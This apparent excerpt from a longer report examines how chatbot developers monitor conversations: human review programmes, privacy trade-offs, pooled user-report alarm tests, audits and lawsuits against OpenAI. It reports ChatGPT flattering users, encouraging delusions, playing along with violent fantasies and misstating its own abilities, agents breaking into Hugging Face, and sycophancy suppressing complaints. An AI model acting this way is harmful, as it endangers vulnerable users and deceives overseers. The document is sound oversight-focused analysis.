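Outsiders cannot tell whether the extra referrals have made anyone safer. The post links to two news stories as examples of referrals that made a difference, but it doesn't give figures on how many referrals led to an arrest, an offer of help or a wasted visit. OpenAI also hasn't published how many cases its investigators considered and rejected, which would show how cautious it still is. It has promised to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with data for the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months.

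The wider criteria also create more work. Under the old standard, a reviewer could quickly set aside a conversation that named no target. Now the reviewer has to judge what an ambiguous conversation implies, and more cases will go to the small number of people who can do a full investigation. Without more staff, the queue could get longer.

### Project Lily

OpenAI employs far more people to rate answers than any source has counted among its investigators. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked documents and real prompts, describes a programme in which hundreds of contractors read a steady stream of ChatGPT conversations, some of them in full. The contractors read them to improve the model, and their instructions include making ChatGPT less sycophantic and less likely to present itself as human.

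International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily* describes how a contractor reads part of a conversation, summarises what the user was trying to do, then criticises several versions of ChatGPT's reply and scores each from 1 to 7. The contractor also sees a "user memories summary", an overview of the person's past dealings with ChatGPT. OpenAI wants fewer emojis, less "AI-speak" and more restrained language.

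A contractor who scores several versions of a reply gives the developer more information from each conversation read. Scoring four replies without ties, for example, shows which reply is better in each of six pairs. The contractor also sees alternatives, which users usually do not, and has no personal stake. If Shapira and colleagues' conjecture about bias is right, these ratings should reward flattery less than users' ratings do.

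Contractors may miss a fault that develops over weeks, even with the summary of memories. One contractor complained that the guidelines change often and have sometimes contradicted each other. A reward model trained on scores from before and after such a change will learn a mixture of the two sets of rules. Contractors also read only a small fraction of the conversations. If 300 of them worked full time and read four conversations an hour, they would read 48,000 a week, or about one in every 21,000 at a service with a billion conversations a week.

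The programme does show that a developer can recruit many readers when it wants to. The same contractor said the work paid more than $50 an hour. At $50, the 3,000 reviewers in the earlier hypothetical, who read every flag from a billion weekly conversations, would cost about $312 million a year in pay, or about 35 cents for each of ChatGPT's 900 million users. Investigators need more training than raters, and the true cost would be higher, but money alone does not explain why so few people would read flagged conversations.

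### Staffing at other developers

Anthropic confirmed to 404 Media, which published Cox's report, that it also uses human review to improve its models, but only for Claude users who have switched on a setting called "Help improve our AI models". Google has disclosed a similar process more openly than OpenAI, according to International Business Times. None of these accounts gives the number of people who investigate flagged conversations at Anthropic or Google, so nobody can compare their staffing with OpenAI's.

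xAI, Elon Musk's company, has reduced the number of people who do this kind of work. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that it had laid off about 500 members of the annotation team that helped to train its chatbot, Grok. The company told staff that it wanted fewer general tutors and many more specialists. A specialist in medicine or mathematics can catch errors that a general rater would miss. But there is no obvious specialist for a conversation about a lonely evening or a family quarrel, where sycophancy can do a lot of damage.

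Blaming these cuts for Grok's later behaviour would be wrong. Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), a republished Observer investigation, describes a 51-year-old sign-maker who became convinced that Grok was alive. Doctors detained him in a psychiatric hospital in April 2025, five months before the layoffs. The article reports that Grok 4.1 was the most dangerous of five models in one test of responses to delusions, and cites former employees who told The Verge that Musk was "actively" trying to make Grok "more unhinged". If that is true, a larger team of raters might not have made the chatbot safer, because raters follow the company's guidelines.

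### The privacy objection

Users do not expect anyone to read their conversations, which is a problem for every proposal to have people read more of them. Someone who works with the Project Lily prompts told Cox that users would not imagine "some contractor somewhere" analysing their chats. In several of the conversations, the user had asked ChatGPT to keep the exchange confidential. ChatGPT cannot guarantee this, because OpenAI decides who reads the text.

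OpenAI removes names, addresses, emails and phone numbers with software it calls a Privacy Filter, and contractors do not see usernames. The company says the filter can miss unusual identifying details and details that matter only in context, particularly in short conversations. Removing names also doesn't make a person anonymous. Suppose a summary of someone's memories mentions a town of 20,000 people and an illness that affects one person in 10,000. About two people would fit that description, and a contractor who lives nearby may know which one it is.

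Users can opt out, but only if they know about the setting. OpenAI includes people on its Free, Plus and Pro plans by default, and opting out does not cover earlier conversations. When 404 Media asked whether OpenAI had ever told users explicitly that contractors might read their prompts, the company did not answer directly. It later pointed to a page explaining that people may review content to "improve model performance". This could become a legal problem in the European Union. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the EU's highest court ruled in 2025 that the company collecting users' data must inform them. OpenAI therefore cannot leave this to the firms that recruit and pay the contractors.

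Asking users for permission first, as Anthropic says it does, is fairer to them. But it may leave out many of the people who are ashamed or afraid, and so may OpenAI's exclusion of temporary chats from its simulations.

Better filters for personal information can reduce the loss of privacy when contractors rate answers, but they can do much less in safety investigations. A contractor choosing the less flattering of two replies does not need to know who the user is, so the developer can remove a lot of personal information without spoiling the rating. An investigator who may have to call the police or a parent needs to know who the user is, and also needs the surrounding conversation, because a single alarming sentence may come from a novel.

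Privacy arguments can also serve a company's own interests. OpenAI's lawyers cited users' privacy as a reason for referring few users to the police, while the company was letting contractors read conversations to improve its product. The two positions can be reconciled, since a police visit intrudes on someone's life far more than an anonymous rating does. But letting contractors read conversations to improve ChatGPT makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that privacy rules out reading more of them for safety.

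A better argument for restraint is that reading more conversations may drive away the people it should protect. A teenager who expects the police may stop telling ChatGPT that he is angry, and may not tell anyone else. It is unclear how often this would happen. OpenAI could study this by comparing how users behave before and after they learn that people may read their conversations, though an experiment on users in distress would raise ethical problems.

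### Reading conversations to correct the model

The case of the Texas teenager involved a fault in ChatGPT as well as a possible threat from the user. ChatGPT played along with his fantasies for hours, although OpenAI's rules called for it to refuse help with planning violence. In the discussion The Wall Street Journal described, employees debated whether to report him. Someone may also have sent the conversation to the researchers who train the model, but Mint's account doesn't mention this or name those researchers among the departments at the meeting.

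A ban or a referral would not have corrected this fault. If ChatGPT would play along with one teenager, it would probably do so with others whose conversations no classifier flagged. For the same reason, ChatGPT's answers can be worth studying even when the investigator rightly decides that the user is harmless.

OpenAI does have a separate process for improving ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* describes five steps, the first of which is to define the problem and its different forms. The company also updated the Model Spec to state more explicitly that ChatGPT should respect users' relationships with other people and should not affirm ungrounded beliefs that may be connected with mental distress. These rules are for the model, so they would apply to a conversation like Brooks's even though he had done nothing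 wrong. OpenAI has not explained how a case that an investigator finds would enter the five-step process.

OpenAI's outside advisers also have a limited view of this work. One member of its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI told The Observer, anonymously, that members did not know how the company had estimated the number of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania. The member added that the council talks to employees who already take these problems seriously and has no direct contact with the rest of the company. This is one person's impression from February 2026, but it suggests that the advisers cannot follow a harmful conversation from detection to a change in the model.

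Under safeguards that OpenAI announced in October 2026, ChatGPT will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and will be able to end a conversation automatically when someone seems fixated on violence. OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. Ending the conversation automatically would have stopped ChatGPT from playing along with the Texas teenager for hours, with no need to wait for an investigator. But this works only when the software detects the fixation, and it does not train the model to respond better in the conversations that continue.

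Two recent lawsuits against OpenAI show the difference between policing users and correcting the model. British Columbia accuses the company of failing to alert the police about a user whose conversations it had detected. In October 2026, eight American states sued over harm to users, especially teenagers. According to *OpenAI annonce des restrictions plus strictes sur les informations liées aux armes*, the states want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works.

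## Monitoring practices that have been proposed or required

Allan Brooks sent OpenAI a detailed complaint, but nobody can tell from one complaint whether ChatGPT has misled one person or thousands. A support agent who reads it sees an odd case. If 40 other people describe something similar to 40 other agents, perhaps nobody will notice that the complaints are related.

### Pooling individual reports

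*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people affected by a particular AI system report their experiences, and that an administrator combine the reports over time and act when certain patterns appear. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity. In a speculative example, OpenAI collects transcripts and comments from ChatGPT users. If these show that a new model is dangerously sycophantic, the company restores the old one and investigates why its own tests did not detect the fault.

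The reports could cover more than a thumbs-down can. One suggested format describes a series of conversations, such as two weeks in which the model kept calling the reporter's partner a "chosen one". A husband or sister might complain about a chatbot when the user is delighted with it and will not. This would add the views of some people whom user ratings leave out, although relatives know only what the user tells or shows them.

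The United States already has two large public reporting systems, which handle reports differently. The Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) collects reports of illness after vaccination, and officials look for problems reported unusually often with a particular vaccine. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no enforcement action or legislation that resulted from the bank complaints, although academics who analysed the complaints together found troubling trends. OpenAI's handling of Brooks's emails was closer to the bureau's approach.

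In April 2025, social media pooled users' complaints by accident. Dai, Raji and colleagues suspect that likes and reposts on Twitter helped OpenAI see that many users had the same complaint. Around the same time, people described "spiritual delusions" on Reddit and journalists covered them, but these were individual stories and did not draw as decisive a response.

Counting Reddit posts can still be informative. Dai, Raji and colleagues summarise an analysis of the r/ChatGPT forum, which found that posts about using the chatbot for therapy, companionship or emotional support grew substantially after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. Someone monitoring the forum could have seen this growth almost as it happened. The posts cannot show how common such use was, or that GPT-4o caused the increase.

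### A test that raises an alarm

Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out how many reports should be enough to raise an alarm. Their test looks for groups that account for a larger share of reports than of the people using the system. Let μ⁰ be a group's share of users and μ its share of reports. The administrator chooses a factor β, greater than 1, and tests whether

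μ > β·μ⁰.

Reports arrive one at a time, and the administrator will want to check after each one. With an ordinary significance test this is a mistake, because anyone who checks often enough will eventually see a chance cluster. One of the methods in the paper avoids the problem by keeping a score that works like a gambler's money. The score starts at 1, and each report multiplies it by

1 + λ(*X* − β·μ⁰),

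where *X* is 1 if the reporter belongs to the group and 0 otherwise, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bet. If the group's true share of reports is no more than β·μ⁰, the bets do not make money on average. The chance that the score ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, however often the administrator looks.

Suppose a developer gives a new version of its chatbot to 10% of users and treats them as the group. It sets β at 1.5, to test whether they send more than 15% of the reports, and sets λ at 1. Each report from a user of the new version multiplies the score by 1.85, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by 0.85. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, the alarm sounds when the score reaches 20.

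If 12 of the first 40 reports, fairly evenly spread, come from users of the new version, the score is about 17. If the next report also comes from one of them, the score jumps to 31 and the alarm sounds. A simpler test in the same paper compares the number of reports from the group with a rising threshold. That test would have needed 19 of the first 41 reports to raise the alarm, rather than 13.

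A developer will usually want to watch many groups at once, which gives chance more opportunities to produce a cluster. Dai, Gradu and colleagues correct for this by multiplying the alarm level by the number of groups. With 20 groups it rises from 20 to 400. If 30% of reports keep coming from users of the new version, the score reaches 20 after about 42 reports and 400 after about 85, so watching 20 times as many groups only doubles the wait. (The published method learns the size of the bet from earlier reports, so it would take somewhat longer.)

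The alarm shows that a group is over-represented among reports. To conclude that the group has suffered more harm, the administrator must assume something about who reports, which cannot be determined from the reports alone. If the number of reports per harmful experience is at most *b* times as high in the group as among all users, the group's risk of harm is at least β/*b* times the average. If *b* is 1.25 in the example, users of the new version face at least 1.2 times the average risk.

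### Results with vaccine and mortgage data

Dai, Gradu and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination. Researchers now know that the vaccines raise this risk in young men. They replayed the reports in order of arrival, with 29 groups defined by age and sex, β set at 2 and a 10% chance of a false alarm. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, which would have been on 23 March 2021, before studies confirmed that young men were the worst-affected group.

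The researchers had an easier task than a chatbot developer has. They already knew to look at myocarditis, which doctors had first noticed in individual patients, and they could estimate each group's share of vaccinated people from government statistics. No such statistics exist for a chatbot's users unless the developer publishes them, so an outside body would need the company's help to run the test.

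The second trial used data on 2019 mortgage applications to three large American lenders. No real reports existed, so the researchers simulated which rejected applicants would complain. They searched 115 groups for those in which lenders rejected financially healthy applicants unusually often. The number of reports required depended heavily on β, which sets how large an excess the administrator wants to establish. When financially healthy applicants were the most likely to complain, the betting test raised its first alarm after an average of 638 reports with β at 1.2. With β at 1.8 it needed about 16,400, and in one run out of 100 it had raised no alarm after 40,000.

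When people with weaker finances complained more, alarms came sooner but were less informative. In one such simulation, a faster approximate test first flagged groups whose real risk averaged only 5% above that of all applicants.

### How the test would handle sycophancy

A comparison between groups cannot detect a fault that affects everyone equally. OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made ChatGPT more flattering, reached all users within two days, leaving nobody on the old version for comparison. A staged release allows that comparison, provided that the first stage lasts long enough for reports to accumulate and the people in it resemble other users. The "alpha" phase that OpenAI later promised relies on volunteers, who may be more enthusiastic or more critical than most users. Slower releases also delay improvements, including safety fixes.

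Sycophancy also discourages the reports on which the test depends. Suppose the new version harms twice as many people, but each is half as likely to complain because the chatbot has convinced them that nothing is wrong. The number of reports stays the same, so the test raises no alarm. The absence of an alarm is therefore not evidence of safety, though an alarm is still evidence of harm if the assumption about reporting holds.

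Small groups also take longer to detect. In the example, people using the new version made up 10% of users but filed 30% of reports. A group with 2% of users and 6% of reports is also over-represented threefold, but the score would need about 250 reports to reach 20. The administrator would also have to define the group beforehand. In Williams and colleagues' simulations, the chatbot could learn to exploit people who had nothing in common except how they replied, which no reporting form records. Dai, Gradu and colleagues hope for future methods that identify the groups automatically.

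### Junk reports and reluctant developers

Dai, Raji and colleagues call it a serious concern that many reports would be worthless if millions of people were invited to submit them. They mention "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a product with hostile reviews. They reply that nobody can know how bad the problem would be without running such a system, and that statisticians can adjust for uneven reporting.

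The effect of junk reports depends on who sends them. Suppose that half of the reports in the earlier example are worthless and come from all users alike. The share from the new version falls from 30% to 20%, and with the best fixed bet, the score takes about 330 reports to reach 20 instead of 42. Random junk therefore delays the alarm but does not cause false alarms. A campaign by people who dislike the new version is more dangerous, because its reports would all come from one group and look like a real fault. The alarm should therefore start an investigation, in which someone reads the reports, rather than an automatic rollback.

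Pooling reports does not require much private information. The mortgage version of the test uses only the reporter's age, sex and race. A useful report about a chatbot would need a description or transcript. The person sending it has chosen to share it, unlike a user whose conversation a developer samples at random, but other people mentioned in the transcript have not made that choice.

A more stubborn problem is that the administrator may do nothing with the results. Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users in 2020 and 2021 and found that the site's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos people regretted watching. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the study. A developer that runs its own reporting system can keep the findings to itself. Outside bodies have less reason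 to hide findings but often run out of money, and Dai, Raji and colleagues mention a now-defunct browser extension for checking Uber drivers' pay.

FairFare, a project that pooled ride-hailing drivers' pay data, helped drivers to organise and influenced legislation. In a hospital system, clinicians' comments on an AI tool that writes up appointments revealed kinds of error that might affect patients' safety. However, Dai, Raji and colleagues know of no public system in mainstream use that does all this for an AI product. The case for one rests on evidence from other fields and small trials.

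### Flaw reports from outside researchers

Longpre and colleagues' 2025 proposal concerns people who deliberately look for faults. It covers standard reports, legal protection for researchers and disclosures shared among developers. Dai, Raji and colleagues say it includes a worksheet for describing a flaw and a sample procedure for handling the report.

Such a scheme would help with several weaknesses in current reporting channels. A researcher who finds that a chatbot encourages delusions now has much the same options as any other user, and may worry that the testing broke the company's terms. Sharing reports among developers matters because chatbots from different companies can have the same fault, and a report to one developer doesn't help users of another company's chatbot.

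Flaw reports suit faults that a researcher can demonstrate with an example. If a prompt reliably produces instructions for a weapon, the report can include the prompt. A single flattering answer proves little, so a report about sycophancy would have to show how often it happens. Outsiders could label enough answers to detect a large change in that rate, but most volunteers could not label enough to detect a rise of one percentage point.

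Dai, Raji and colleagues see flaw disclosure as a useful part of a reporting system but not a substitute for one. Bug bounty programmes typically try to fix each bug separately, but a pattern across many reports may show a fault that no single report demonstrates. They also point out that formal adversarial testing is often done before release with invited participants, who may not use the product as ordinary people do.

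### Support staff and long conversations

Adler focuses on what a company can do with its existing teams. Based on Brooks's emails, he recommends staffing user support properly. To stop the chatbot from making false promises about its abilities, he suggests giving it an up-to-date list of its features and requiring honesty about them in the company's principles for the model. If that list had included the real reporting form, ChatGPT could have told Brooks about it when he asked the chatbot to alert OpenAI.

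These measures take little work compared with reading conversations at large. A company only needs to pick out the few support messages that describe serious harm and send them to someone who can recognise a fault in the model. On the earlier estimate, that means about a day of reading a week. Investigating the cases would take longer, and it is unclear from one well-documented failure how many others better staffing would prevent.

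Brooks's case also raises the question of how to check a conversation that goes wrong slowly. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (2025) proposes using a second model to check conversations for signs of an unhealthy one-sided attachment. In repeated passes, this model evaluates each user message and chatbot reply in light of everything said before. A small feasibility study with Claude Opus 4.1 found that the approach can help flag such signs, but did not establish how many false alarms it would produce across millions of ordinary conversations.

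Rereading the whole conversation at every check takes a lot of computation. Suppose a conversation has 2,000 messages of 500 words each, or a million words, about the length of Brooks's. A checker that reread everything at every message would read about a billion words in total, while one that did so every 100 messages would read 10.5 million. Delusions that develop over weeks do not require a check every few minutes, so checking every 100 messages would lose little in a case like this. It would be too slow for someone in immediate danger, so a developer would also want to run a quick classifier on single messages.

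### Random audits and published figures

Human readers can check whether a grading model misses some kind of flattery by labelling a random sample of the conversations it has labelled. Three people reading nine conversations an hour each could cover about 1,000 a week. If 10% of conversations are flattering, they could estimate that share to within about two percentage points after one week and half a point after three months.

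If the automated figure stays level over several months while the human figure rises from 10% to 12%, the chatbot has probably learned a form of flattery that the grading model does not detect. An audit of this size is too small to find rare disasters, but sycophancy is common enough for it to detect. The readers would need clear criteria and training, because people often fail to recognise flattery. The audit would also intrude on the privacy of users who had done nothing to prompt a review.

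Outsiders would benefit from seeing monitoring results. Adler has called on AI companies to disclose more, but warns that they tend to publish what reflects well on them, according to Santa Clara University's *about chatbot psychosis*. A company can do this even with accurate figures by choosing which ones to report. For example, if reviewers handle 900 of 1,000 flags within a day and never open the other 100, the median time for completed cases will stay under a day no matter how long the rest go unread. Readers would learn more from the number of unread flags and the age of the oldest.

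Developers have good reason to withhold the exact settings of a classifier or the weights of a reward signal, since publishing them could expose trade secrets or help people evade detection. These are weak reasons to withhold the size of a backlog, because competitors would learn almost nothing from it about how the model works. Disclosing that a backlog is very long might encourage someone who hopes that nobody is reading, but the company could remove that danger by shortening the backlog.

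### Legal duties to report and monitor

Chapter IX of the EU AI Act covers the monitoring of products after they reach the market, and Dai, Gradu and colleagues single out Articles 85 and 87 as concerning reports of harm by individuals. The United Nations General Assembly's first resolution on AI also encourages ways for users and third parties to report misuse and incidents. An executive order by President Biden, no longer in force, required the US health department to set up a central record of incidents. Dai, Raji and colleagues observe that such policies are high-level and don't specify how the reporting should work.

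Incident-reporting systems are poorly suited to tracking gradual changes such as rising sycophancy, because an incident normally has a date and a victim. The AI Incident Database consists mostly of news events, and the OECD's monitor gathers headlines from around the world. Either could include a suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot, but neither would include a rise in flattering conversations from 10% to 11%. At a billion conversations a week, that rise would mean 10 million more flattering conversations each week.

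A duty to report incidents would cover sycophancy mainly when it led to the worst outcomes, and only if someone connected those outcomes with the chatbot. Legislators could fill this gap by requiring developers to run an agreed sycophancy test on every version and report any increase beyond a fixed amount. Legislators would have to revise the test regularly, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass it.

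New York and California require chatbots to remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human, according to the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Inspectors can easily check whether a reminder appears, but reminders give the developer no information about how the model is behaving. The researchers whose work the university describes also say the evidence does not support the idea that people will become less attached to a chatbot if they remember it is a machine. Cheng and colleagues' results on advice labelled as AI-written are consistent with this.

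### The suits by eight American states

State attorneys general in the US have relied on older laws. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional" answers and demanded more rigorous safety testing. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the letter referred to at least six deaths in which chatbots allegedly played a part.

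On 14 October 2026 Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states each filed in their own courts but coordinated their cases, share the same lawyers and use long identical passages. Their main accusation is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. They say that ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

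Sycophancy is central to the states' argument. They cite it, along with ChatGPT's imitation of human emotion, as evidence that OpenAI set out to manipulate users and make them dependent. Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, accuses the company of "embedding a trained tendency toward agreement that overwhelms existing safety guardrails", as quoted in RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026). OpenAI's own account of April 2025 supports the claim that training made one version more agreeable, but the states will need other evidence to show that the company intended this.

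The complaints allege that OpenAI did too little safety testing between releases. Bernard and Hendrix report that the complaints also cite warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics that should have made the company aware of the dangers. Similarly, staff had doubts about the flattering update, but managers released it anyway.

Eight US states suing OpenAI want courts to order changes to how ChatGPT works and to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to a Reuters story carried by Report, *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). They are also seeking penalties and damages. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) adds that they want the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports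 that some states want OpenAI to delete personal information it allegedly collected unlawfully from minors. None of these reported demands would require the company to count users' complaints about the model, read them within a set time or publish the results. A court that orders changes to ChatGPT will need a measure of this kind to tell whether they have worked.

OpenAI replied that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry, "not just one company". The allegations have not been proven.

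A gradual change can count against a company more easily under consumer protection law than under a duty to report incidents. The states can compare what OpenAI told the public with how ChatGPT behaved over months, without having to identify the day on which it became too agreeable. But a court looks at the evidence long after users have been exposed to the fault.

These suits may also make developers less willing to publish information about their failures, because the states cite OpenAI's own admissions about the attack in which its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Requiring every developer to make the same disclosures would weaken the incentive to withhold them, since no company could then gain by disclosing less than its competitors.

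Secrecy also carries legal risks. California sued OpenAI over the same attack in November 2026, alleging that the company had tested dangerous models without adequate monitoring. The case is about autonomous agents rather than user feedback, but Attorney General Rob Bonta also complains that nobody knows the true extent of the company's violations because of its "lack of transparency" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).
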